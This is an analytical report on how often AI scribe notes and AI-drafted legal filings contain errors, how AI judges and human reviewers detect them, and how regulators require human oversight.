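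Judging each fact separately helped more than having the list of facts. When a judge received the list but still gave one overall score, its result on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.79 for a system that gave a verdict on each fact. An average also hides omissions, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes it. Human reviewers might also do better answering each item on a checklist than giving an overall rating, although this experiment did not test people.

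The system has to identify which facts matter, which takes judgement. When two models graded the importance of the same details without written criteria, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written criteria, agreement between two graders was 0.66, though the models and details differed between the two comparisons.

There are good reasons not to hand the review over to these systems yet. Even the better method missed almost two thirds of the omissions, and both caught almost none when the fact missing from one section appeared under another heading. On 261 real notes from the scribe audit, the two methods flagged 22% and 44% of the notes in which the audit had verified no error. The audit could have missed errors, so some of those flags may have been right, but a doctor who gets that many warnings may start to ignore them. After recalibration on these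 notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission, with 5.2% false alarms.

The fact-by-fact system was also worse than the ordinary judges at noticing added or altered content, so a clinic using it would need a separate check that goes through D. Because all these judges read the transcript rather than the audio, they cannot find a misheard drug name that appears in both the transcript and the note.

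The weakness at catching omissions may be specific to AI judges. Fox and colleagues cite a study with planted errors in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they missed most of both. That study used AI-drafted messages to patients rather than notes, so the comparison is rough.

An AI reviewer can also rely too heavily on its source. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested AI judges that check whether a cited document is still in force. With a correct record of which documents had replaced which, the judges did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers removed entries from the record, the judges missed many replaced documents that they had caught when given only the texts, usually without mentioning the gap. Labelling the record as incomplete or unverified brought three of the four judges most of the way back to the results they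 had with no record, including the false alarms. For these judges, an incomplete source could be worse than no source, just as an empty allergy list might falsely reassure Dr Brown.

### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers can usually check an AI draft much more easily than doctors can, because they can look up whether a cited judgment exists, and the judgment stays on record after they sign the brief. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for checking citations against court records. People still cite invented cases in court filings, more than three years after a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

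The researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 court cases involving AI-invented material by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models, but the count alone isn't enough to tell whether drafts contain fewer inventions or people check them more.

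Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. It mostly includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that courts probably overlook many inventions, do not mention all those they notice, and often issue decisions that are hard to find online. The database therefore shows that skipped or failed checks are common enough to matter, but not what share of lawyers skip them. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to check a citation.

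Trained lawyers can also fail to check AI output against the source. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft written by the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented. The lawyer had the source and the training to check the quotations himself, and had been specifically warned that the draft was unreliable, but he relied on Claude to correct its own errors.

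Evidently, people don't always check AI output even when checking is easy. A lawyer who looks up 20 citations and finds them all genuine has spent time and changed nothing, which makes it tempting to skip the next check.

Different errors need different checks. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were nonexistent cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A database lookup identifies the nonexistent cases. A lawyer has to search the judgment to find a false quotation, and read and understand it to find a misrepresentation.

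None of these checks reveals a precedent that the draft should have cited but didn't. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a change to US court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. A lawyer could follow that rule and still miss a case that defeats her client's argument, because finding it takes new research.

### What the law requires of human reviewers

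Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, and remain aware of automation bias. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that overseers must also be able to stop the system or override its output.

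These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the date as 2 August 2028. A scribe would have to meet Article 14 only if it counted as high-risk.

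The EU AI Act requires two people to separately verify some biometric identifications, such as face matches, before anyone acts on them. *EU AI Act human oversight* stresses that a second person who merely countersigns is not enough. But separate checks give less protection if both people look at the same poor photograph.

Article 14 of the AI Act relies heavily on awareness of automation bias, but a doctor can understand the bias and still skim her thirtieth note of the day. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a clinic, one contextual cause could be a schedule with no time for review.

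Since 2016, US law has, by contrast, exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, on several conditions. One is that the software is intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this condition in its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. The condition concerns recommendations, so it has little bearing on a scribe that only drafts notes.

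Article 14 and the US condition both deal with what a reviewer should be able to do, but neither sets a minimum error detection rate or requires anyone to measure the actual rate. A hospital could train every doctor about automation bias and give them all a way to override the system without finding out whether they catch one in ten wrong drafts or nine in ten.

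## How often AI-drafted notes are wrong

A clinic needs to know how many AI-drafted notes are wrong before it can work out what share of them its doctors catch. Published estimates of how many AI scribe notes contain errors range from about 5% to nearly all. The products differ, but much of this range comes from how researchers count errors.

### What an error rate depends on

The draft error rate is the share of drafts with at least one error, but some studies count errors per sentence, per fact or per visit instead. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found fabrications in 1.47% of them. That sounds like very little. But if a note has 30 sentences, and each has an independent 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication, the share of notes with at least one is

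1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

In practice errors cluster in some notes, so the share would probably be below 36%, but still many times 1.47%.

The error rate can depend just as much on how serious a problem must be to count. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors rated 356 AI-drafted notes from their own visits. About 32% of the drafts had some problem, but only 5.3% had one that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

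The errors a count can include also depend on what the notes are checked against. The doctors in that study probably relied mostly on memory, so their ratings leave out anything they had forgotten. In an experiment with simulated medication histories that Fox and colleagues cite, adding video to the audio removed almost all of a scribe's omissions, so an audit that compares notes with an audio transcript could miss many of those omissions.

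Finally, the measured error rate depends on what counts as an error. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge check notes that a language model had drafted from 100 consultations. When they told the judge to mark as a hallucination anything that nobody had explicitly said, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. When they allowed reasonable medical inferences and gave the judge reference material on diagnoses and drug names, the rate for the same notes fell to 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

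The researchers work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, and they argue that the lower figure is the right one. They are right about some of the flags. If a patient says "Glucophage" and the note says "metformin", the drug's generic name, the note is correct. But their looser standard also accepts phrases such as "in no acute distress" when the vital signs are normal, and any diagnosis that a trained clinician could reasonably infer. A later reader would assume that a doctor had observed the lack of distress and made the diagnosis, even if no doctor had.

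Clinicians disagree too, so asking them doesn't settle the question. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### The audit of 565 notes

*One note in three*, the audit by Fox and colleagues that found the false aspirin allergy, is useful here because it measures how much its own method affected the result. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Of these consultations, 57 were mock UK primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated US outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves and put traps for the software in 30 of them. One product wrote two notes per consultation in different templates, which brought the total to 565.

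An AI model then checked every note twelve times. Eleven passes each looked for one kind of failure, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 candidate errors, and filtering by the model's own importance ratings removed more than half. For each of the remaining 5,898, two AI models from different developers read the full note and transcript and tried to refute the candidate, and a third model decided when they disagreed. This review left 618 candidates.

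These 618 verified findings came from 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). One note had 18. The total overstates the number of separate mistakes because several passes could find the same one. The researchers used a model to group the findings that a single correction would fix, and got about 265 distinct errors.

The largest group of findings (111) concerned allergies and medication. In one case, the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. In another, the patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another 93 findings were invented identities. When one patient's name was inaudible, the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

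Using a written rubric, an AI model graded 476 of the findings, more than three quarters, as critical, meaning that they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. This share doesn't apply to all scribe errors, because the importance rating and the panel had already removed most of the trivial ones.

The three products had errors in 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3% of their notes, but this is not a fair ranking. The product with the lowest rate received each consultation as text, so it could not transcribe a drug name wrongly, while the other two worked from replayed audio. In the companion paper on AI judges, Fox and colleagues warn against using any of the results to choose or reject a scribe.

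The headline figure also depended on the mix of consultations. Of the notes from the UK consultations, 43.4% had a verified error, compared with 18.3% of those from the scenarios with traps.

### How one instruction changed the count

Each model on the panel was instructed to refute a candidate error if refuting it was at all defensible, and to reject it when uncertain. To measure the effect of this instruction, Fox and colleagues had one of the models reassess the 1,295 candidates from 115 of the notes, with the same transcripts and settings. This time they asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

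With the first instruction the model accepted 9.3% of the candidates as real errors, and with the second it accepted 79.0%.

Fox and colleagues call the first instruction strict and the second lenient, which can be confusing. A strict reviewer demands strong proof before recording an error, so strict review makes the scribe look better. The table shows the results for the same 115 notes.

| Reviewer | Candidates accepted | Notes with an accepted error | Omissions as a share of accepted errors |
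|---|---|---|---|
| First model, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| Second model, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| First model, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

Changing the model also had a large effect, since the second model flagged about twice as many notes as the first under the same strict instruction. A panel flagged almost the same number of notes as the first model alone.

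The lenient reviewer accepted all 134 errors that the panel had accepted, plus 889 more. Many of the additional errors were true statements under the wrong heading. The panel accepted 4.3% of these candidate errors, and the lenient reviewer accepted 88.5%. Both judgments are reasonable, because a misplaced sentence is easy to defend as accurate, but most doctors would still want to move it.

Neither figure is the true error rate. The lenient count is probably closer to the amount of editing a careful doctor would want to do. The strict count covers errors that are hard to dispute but can leave out dangerous ones.

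### Human checks and limits of the audit

Two clinicians checked samples of the flagged errors. One, an author of the study, upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and the other, who had no part in the study, upheld 12 of 12. They also accepted 13 rejected candidates that the panel had rated important, and graded 11 of them critical. Unless the clinicians were accepting whatever was flagged, their standard was closer to the lenient one, and the strict count omits errors that doctors would consider serious.

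The audit also misses any error that none of the twelve passes proposed. Nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that the importance rating removed, so some real errors may be among them.

Other features of the design could make the rate too high. The products had no patient record, so they could not look up a patient's name or sex. Without the invented identities and calendar dates, the rate falls to 24.8%. The rate for a scribe connected to a record system could be higher or lower than this, because a record might not prevent all of those errors and might prevent others.

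The consultations were all simulated or scripted, covered only primary and outpatient care in English, and were shorter and less messy than real ones. The notes date from June and August 2026, and none of the products supplied a version number, so later auditors could not tell exactly which software had changed. The researchers ran the panel only once, so how much the count would vary between runs is unknown.

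Fox and colleagues did the work at Composo, where they build commercial AI evaluation tools, so they benefit if buyers worry about how to measure errors. They didn't use their own commercial products in the measurement, and they published their prompts and all 618 findings. They withheld the notes because the scribes' terms of service restrict republication. Outsiders can read what was said in each consultation but not the notes the scribes produced.

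### Simulated visits and doctors' own ratings

Human reviewers have found both higher and lower error rates. For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro and colleagues (2025) turned 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A medical resident read the doctor's part and a researcher read the patient's, while one of two commercial AI scribes drafted a note. Two different residents read each script with each product, which produced 44 drafts. The residents then checked the drafts for errors, and two reviewers sorted the errors by type.

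The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts (70%). They had just read the script aloud and were looking for mistakes, so they were much more likely to catch them than a doctor at the end of a clinic. The study did not grade severity, and one of its examples is a note that included too much about irrelevant steroid injections. The 70% is also a rough figure because the study used only 11 scripts.

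The study by Taylor and colleagues is closer to normal practice. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California's Davis health system produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. They rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit (median delay 3.9 hours). They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, fabrications in 11.5%, and real information that was inaccurate, misattributed or included by mistake in 9.3%. The serious errors included a false statement that a patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when this was not part of the plan.

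If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained an error that risked serious harm before anyone edited them. They may not have been typical, since the doctors were volunteers and most rated fewer notes than the researchers had asked for. The ratings also leave out errors the doctors didn't notice, so the true rates are probably higher.

The survey had one advantage over the other audits because it asked whether the draft left out information that the doctor would have included without the AI. This comes close to a comparison with the baseline, but only in one direction, because the survey didn't ask about facts that the AI included and the doctor would have forgotten.

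### Why omissions dominate some audits but not others

In the test by Biro and colleagues, omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Fox and colleagues cite two more studies, in which omissions made up 76.3% of errors for five scribes in simulated visits and 86.3% for notes that ChatGPT wrote from transcripts. In their own audit, the share was only 23.1%.

These percentages are shares of all the errors found in each study, so omissions can make up a high share when there are few fabrications, even if the software leaves out very little. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in the doctors' own ratings at Davis.

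How researchers look for errors affects which kinds they find. In the ChatGPT study, two experts scored the notes against a list of key facts they should contain, so every missing fact counted as an error. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare* reports a total of 23.6 errors per case for that study. Biro and colleagues found 2.9 errors per note. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, only one of the eleven targeted passes looked for omissions.

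Repeated findings may have changed the mix further. The audit's 42 findings about invented examinations come from about 13 distinct errors, or about three findings per error. Its 53 findings about missing diagnoses come from about 32 distinct errors, or fewer than two per error.

The strict instruction to reject arguable candidates also removed a larger share of the suspected omissions than of the suspected fabrications. The panel accepted only 6.1% of the suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of the suspected fabrications. A reviewer can check the transcript to settle whether a dose is wrong, but whether a fact belonged in the note is often arguable.

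To find out why, the researchers had a model examine 40 of the rejected omissions. It attributed 26 of the rejections to the fact being unimportant or not required in that kind of note. In 10 others, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Whether that counts as an omission depends on the reader. An allergy mentioned in a paragraph about the patient's cough is in the note, but a doctor who looks under "Allergies" will not find it.

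Fox and colleagues argue that differences in method alone can produce a spread as wide as the one among the published audits. But the panel's strictness does not fully explain why omissions made up only 23.1% of their verified errors. Only 31% of the candidates were omissions, so omissions made up between 22% and 34% of the accepted errors in every row of the table. If the panel had accepted suspected omissions as readily as suspected fabrications, omissions would have made up about 44% of the verified errors, still less than the lowest share in the other audits. The rest of the gap must come from the search, the products or the consultations. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, so the 23.1% is not evidence that newer scribes leave out less.

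### How often human-written notes are wrong

To show whether AI has made notes worse, a study also has to count the errors in human-written notes by the same standard.

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, compared AI-written notes with physicians' notes. For each of 97 real outpatient visits in five specialties, an AI scribe and a specialist both wrote a note from the recording and transcript. Two reviewers then rated the notes without knowing which was which. They reported hallucinated content in 31% of the AI's notes and 20% of the physicians'. The 31% matches the 31.3% in the audit by Fox and colleagues only by coincidence, because Palm and colleagues' reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question that did not cover omissions.

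Since the same reviewers judged both sets of notes, the difference of 11 percentage points is more informative than either rate alone. It suggests that this scribe added unsupported statements more often than specialists working from the same material. The specialists' rate was still 20%, so a reader who saw only the AI count might blame the software for errors that people make too.

But the physicians' notes in this study differ from those that AI drafts would replace in a clinic. The doctors who wrote them had never met the patients, and one doctor wrote all the notes in each specialty. A doctor who was in the room might correctly record something that nobody said aloud, and a reviewer with only the recording could mistake it for a hallucination. She might also write at the end of a long day and make more mistakes. It isn't clear whether her rate would be above or below 20%.

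The study has other weaknesses. It did not grade how serious the hallucinations were, and the notes date from October 2024. Only 126 of the 930 visits screened were eligible, partly because the researchers excluded recordings that contained anything identifying the patient. All the authors disclosed ties to Suki, which makes the scribe, although the result on hallucinations was unfavourable to its product.

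Other comparisons use overall quality scores instead of error rates, and they disagree about which notes are better. In a study led by Ashok Reddy at the US Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them (UW Medicine, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was largest for a visit about back pain with background noise, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3 (epocrates, *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care*, 2026). For a visit about chest pain, the scores were 42.2 and 34.8. Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult, and NEJM Clinician mentions two with accented speech and one in which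 both people wore masks.

In the Australian trial by Memon and colleagues, unlike in Reddy's study, the AI's notes scored higher than the clinicians' own, averaging 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6 for 18 real appointments. One possible reason for the difference is that these clinicians wrote their notes as part of their normal work, while those in Reddy's study wrote theirs for a test. The AI's notes still scored slightly lower on accuracy, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. Their advantage came mainly from thoroughness and organisation, two of the qualities on which the AI notes did worst in Reddy's study.

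All three comparisons used versions of the same questionnaire, PDQI-9, which may be part of the problem. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two sets of ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of just 0.07. Palm and colleagues report much better agreement, but they used a different statistic. One of their cardiology reviewers also gave consistently lower scores than the others.

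Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) rated the notes of six AI scribes as good to excellent in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, but none of the six consistently produced notes without errors.

### What to demand of a published error rate

NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but Fox and colleagues point out that it sets no standard for producing one. A supplier could meet the requirement with a number that tells the buyer very little. At a minimum, a published rate should come with:

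- The unit and the two numbers behind the percentage, such as 177 of 565 notes.
- The kinds of error that the reviewers looked for, and how serious an error had to be to count. One supplier reported that its scribe captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but treated only major or critical gaps as failures. An error type that nobody looked for is unmeasured, and the report should not present it as zero.
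- The source that the reviewers used, and whether a fact elsewhere in the note counted as present.
- The reviewers' exact instructions, and the rate that a second reviewer or a different standard gives for the same notes.
- The product's version or at least the date, and whether it had access to the patient's record.
- Where the consultations came from, how the researchers chose them, and a confidence interval.
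- The rate for human-written notes of the same consultations, from the same reviewers and with the same method.
- Who did the counting, and whether they sell the product or a competing one.

If a supplier can't provide this, a clinic could do its own count. Finding and checking the errors in all 565 notes cost Fox and colleagues about $530 in AI fees. The clinic would need permission to send patients' conversations to the companies that run the models. A small count may not be enough to choose between products. The sample of 115 notes gave a rate of 27.8%, with a confidence interval of 20.5% to 36.6%, which is too wide to distinguish two scribes whose rates are ten points apart.

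The clinic should collect the human-written notes while it measures the baseline, before it switches on the scribe. It can record some consultations, with the patients' consent, and keep the notes its doctors write about those consultations.

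## How many errors reviewers catch

Official guidance on AI scribes relies on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of guidance documents, found that they agree on the need for checking but differ on what clinicians should look for. One tells them to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete".

A clinic could measure how many errors its doctors catch by comparing its drafts and signed notes with the recordings. But the people making the comparison miss errors too. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), two annotators checked the same 33 notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors that the other found.

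A planted-error test avoids this problem. The evaluator inserts known errors into drafts, so nobody has to find them first, and then measures how many the reviewers catch.

### How to run a planted-error test

The planted errors should resemble the ones the software really makes, so the clinic needs to audit some of its own drafts first. The mix of errors can change the result a lot. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in the audit by Fox and colleagues, and up to 86% in other audits. In an invented example, a doctor who catches 80% of false statements but only 30% of omissions would catch 68% of all errors with the first mix and 37% with the second. The clinic should therefore report a separate detection rate for each type of error.

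Someone other than the writer of the errors should judge how serious they are. In *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote CT reports and inserted up to seven errors in each, all meant to be clinically significant. Radiologists who didn't know what the model had inserted then compared the rewritten reports with the originals. Of the errors they logged, they rated only 29% as significant. They may also have logged differences that the rewriting introduced by accident, so 29% may not be the share of inserted errors that were significant. Still, the result suggests that errors meant to be serious are not always serious.

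*Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* describes a more careful procedure. A radiology resident inserted errors into 100 reports, and board-certified radiologists decided by consensus which errors to keep. This left 397 errors, with a median of four per report. The researchers also added 20 reports without errors. This mix works for testing software, but a doctor who found errors in five of every six draft reports would soon realise she was being tested.

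A test of human reviewers works better with one planted error per altered draft and most drafts left clean. To plant an omission, the evaluator has to remove the fact everywhere it appears in the note. The evaluator also has to check the clean drafts against the recording, because a doctor who spots a real error in one will seem to have raised a false alarm.

The doctors should agree to the test in advance without knowing when it will happen or which drafts the evaluator has altered. They should review the drafts in their usual software during a normal clinic, with the usual number of patients waiting. Notes from past consultations are the safest material, but the doctor will remember little or nothing of those visits. If the evaluator instead alters the draft from a visit that has just ended, she can use her memory as she normally would. In that case, the software must hold the signed note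 and restore the correct text before anyone else can read it, because a planted overdose that reaches the pharmacy could harm the patient.

The evaluator should score whether reviewers correct an error as well as whether they suspect one. A doctor may notice that a dose looks odd but change it to another wrong dose. She may also flag a note with a planted error because of something harmless elsewhere in it, which doesn't count as finding the error.

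### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The hit rate is the share of drafts with a planted error in which the reviewer flags that error. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean drafts in which she flags an error. A hit rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who flags every sentence of every draft will have a perfect hit rate.

Signal-detection theory combines the two rates into one measure. It assumes that each draft makes the reviewer more or less suspicious, and that she flags it when her suspicion passes some threshold. Her levels of suspicion for clean drafts and for altered drafts form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

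d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of 0 means the reviewer flags clean and altered drafts equally often.

Suppose Dr Ahmed reviews 10 altered and 30 clean notes. She flags the planted error in 6 of the altered notes and raises a false alarm in 3 of the clean ones. Her hit rate is 0.6 and her false-alarm rate is 0.1, so

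d' = z(0.6) − z(0.1) ≈ 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5

If she had raised false alarms in 18 of the 30 clean notes, her hit rate would still be 60%, but d' would be 0. If she corrected only 5 of the 6 errors she flagged, her detection rate would be 50%, because that rate includes only errors that the reviewer both finds and corrects.

Ten altered notes are far too few to settle much. For a hit rate p from n altered notes, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

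(p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)) / (1 + k²/n), with k = 1.96

For 6 hits out of 10, the interval for the hit rate is about 31% to 83%, so Dr Ahmed may miss two thirds of the errors or fewer than a fifth. The interval for d' is also too wide to be useful, at roughly 0.5 to 2.5. With 60 hits out of 100, the interval for the hit rate would narrow to about 50% to 69%.

A clinic could reach 100 altered notes by pooling ten doctors' results, but the average might hide one doctor who catches almost no errors. Results from the same doctor also tend to be similar, so the formula would make the pooled interval too narrow.

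### What tests on clinical text have found

Most detection rates come from studies of radiology reports. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues with 200 reports that contained planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, junior radiologists detected 80% of errors and senior radiologists 78%. Physicians who were not radiologists detected 66%, and people who were not physicians detected 38%. Administrative staff who review a clinic's drafts will therefore probably miss more errors than physicians would.

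These rates probably overstate how many errors doctors catch in everyday work. People in a study of error detection are looking for errors, and a misspelling is easier to see than a plausible but false blood pressure. Fox and colleagues cite a more relevant study, in which doctors missed most of the errors that were also planted, this time in AI-drafted messages to patients.

Nobody seems to have published a test that plants errors in AI scribe notes and measures how many of them doctors catch during normal clinics. A clinic that wants to know its detection rate will have to measure it.

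### Corrections at each stage of dictated notes

Zhou and colleagues studied an older way of producing medical notes, using 217 notes that doctors at two US health organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. A student listened to the recordings repeatedly to write an accurate transcript of each, and the researchers compared all three versions with it.

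| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| After speech recognition | 7.4 | 468 | 138 of 217 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 of 217 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 17 of 217 (7.8%) |

O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but most of the fall came from the transcriptionists, who reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 427. The doctors then reduced it by another 20, about half of what was left. With an AI scribe there is usually no transcriptionist, so the doctor is the only person who edits the draft.

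These are net changes rather than detection rates. A doctor who corrects 25 errors and adds 5 also reduces the total by 20. Doctors deleted information from 37 of the notes, and some of those deletions could have removed errors the doctors never noticed.

The doctors corrected some types of error more than others. Medication errors fell from 15 to 6 between the transcriptionist's version and the signed note, but diagnosis errors fell only from 21 to 18, and errors about the physical examination stayed at 15. Doctors may check drug names more carefully than the rest of the note, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

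Some doctors missed obvious gaps in their notes. When a transcriptionist could not make out a word, they typically left a blank with question marks for the doctor to fill in. These marks were still there in 16 of the signed notes, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues say this suggests that some clinicians may not review their notes thoroughly, if at all. They don't report how many notes had blanks before the doctors signed them, so the 16 notes don't show how often doctors missed a blank.

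The study is now mainly of historical interest. Speech recognition in 2016 produced about 38 errors per note, such as "layman will try therapy" for "lamotrigine therapy". Those notes were obviously unfinished, whereas an AI scribe's draft reads like a finished document.

### A test with and without the model's reasoning

Showing reviewers how the AI reached its conclusions might help them. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, built a system that drafts chest X-ray reports. Before it drafts a report, it inspects regions of the image one by one and writes an interpretation of what it finds.

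A radiologist reviewed 100 of the system's reports next to the X-rays and judged that 8 contained clinically significant errors. Two weeks later the radiologist reviewed the same reports, this time with the system's reasoning, and flagged the same 8 plus 3 more. The median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds per report.

The result is only suggestive. Just one radiologist took part, and the session with the reasoning always came second, so the radiologist may have remembered some cases or looked more carefully. The extra 18 seconds might have helped just as much without the reasoning. If the radiologist had changed three verdicts at random, all three would have gone in the same direction a quarter of the time.

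The study also had no independent record of which reports were wrong, so we can't tell whether the three extra flags were correct or how many errors the radiologist missed both times. Researchers could measure both by planting known errors in the reports and having several radiologists review them, half of whom would see the reasoning first.

### Why edits and time are poor substitutes

Data that the software already collects, such as the number of edits, is a poor measure of how many errors reviewers catch. Taylor and colleagues, for example, analysed a vendor's figure for the percentage of each note's content that doctors edited. But changing a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg deletes one character, while turning a paragraph into a list can change half the note. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often restructured drafts in this way.

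In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 44% of GPs who used a scribe said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, and 41% said they corrected nearly all of it. The two groups may not overlap, but at least some GPs seem to edit many notes that have no errors. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, doctors reworded 71 of the 217 notes and added information to 59, but the number of notes with a clinically significant error fell by only 15.

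Review time has similar problems, because the recorded time may include more than reviewing. In Zhou and colleagues' study, "physician review time" ran from when the transcript came back until the doctor signed. The median was over 23 hours and the longest was 146 days, so it mostly measured how long notes waited. Even the time a draft is open on the screen may include a phone call.

Time data can still reveal some skipped reviews. A doctor who signs a two-page note three seconds after opening it hasn't read it. But a doctor who spends three minutes on the note may have only changed the formatting.

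### What makes errors easier to miss

Fluent wording may hide errors from reviewers, but none of the tests above compared the same error in clumsy and fluent wording. An evaluator could do so by planting each version in a different draft.

Some designers want software to mark uncertain words, which O'Kane and colleagues list as a possible future feature. But doctors may not act on these marks, since they signed the 16 notes with blanks still in them, and a blank is the clearest possible mark. Showing the AI's reasoning is also risky. Huang and colleagues describe a case in which the system's reasoning wrongly described the heart as mildly enlarged and the report repeated the error. They warn that a fluent explanation could make such an error more credible.

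**Rare errors.** When most drafts are correct, most of the drafts a doctor flags will be correct too. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error and Dr Ahmed reviews 1,000 of them with her hit rate of 60% and false-alarm rate of 10%. She will flag 30 real errors and raise 95 false alarms. If she gets tired of checking and raises her threshold until she wrongly flags only 2% of correct drafts, her hit rate will fall to about 30%. She will then catch half as many errors as before, even though her ability to recognise them is unchanged, with a d' of 1.5.

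A test in which a quarter of the notes are altered may therefore overstate the hit rate in everyday work. A realistic test needs many more notes, because 100 altered notes at a rate of 5% require 2,000 in total. A clinic could also plant errors regularly as part of doctors' training, to keep them alert. That might lower their threshold for flagging a note, but it would also produce false alarms that take time to check, and the studies above don't show whether it works on clinical notes.

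**Haste.** In the simulations that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that rate, a GP who sees 26 patients a day would spend almost two hours editing. Senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review an average of more than 100 reports a day, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. If each report took 18 seconds longer, as in Huang and colleagues' test, that would add half an hour.

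More time might help reviewers catch more errors, but none of these studies varied the time while keeping everything else the same. A clinic running a planted-error test could easily check this by giving some doctors longer gaps between patients.

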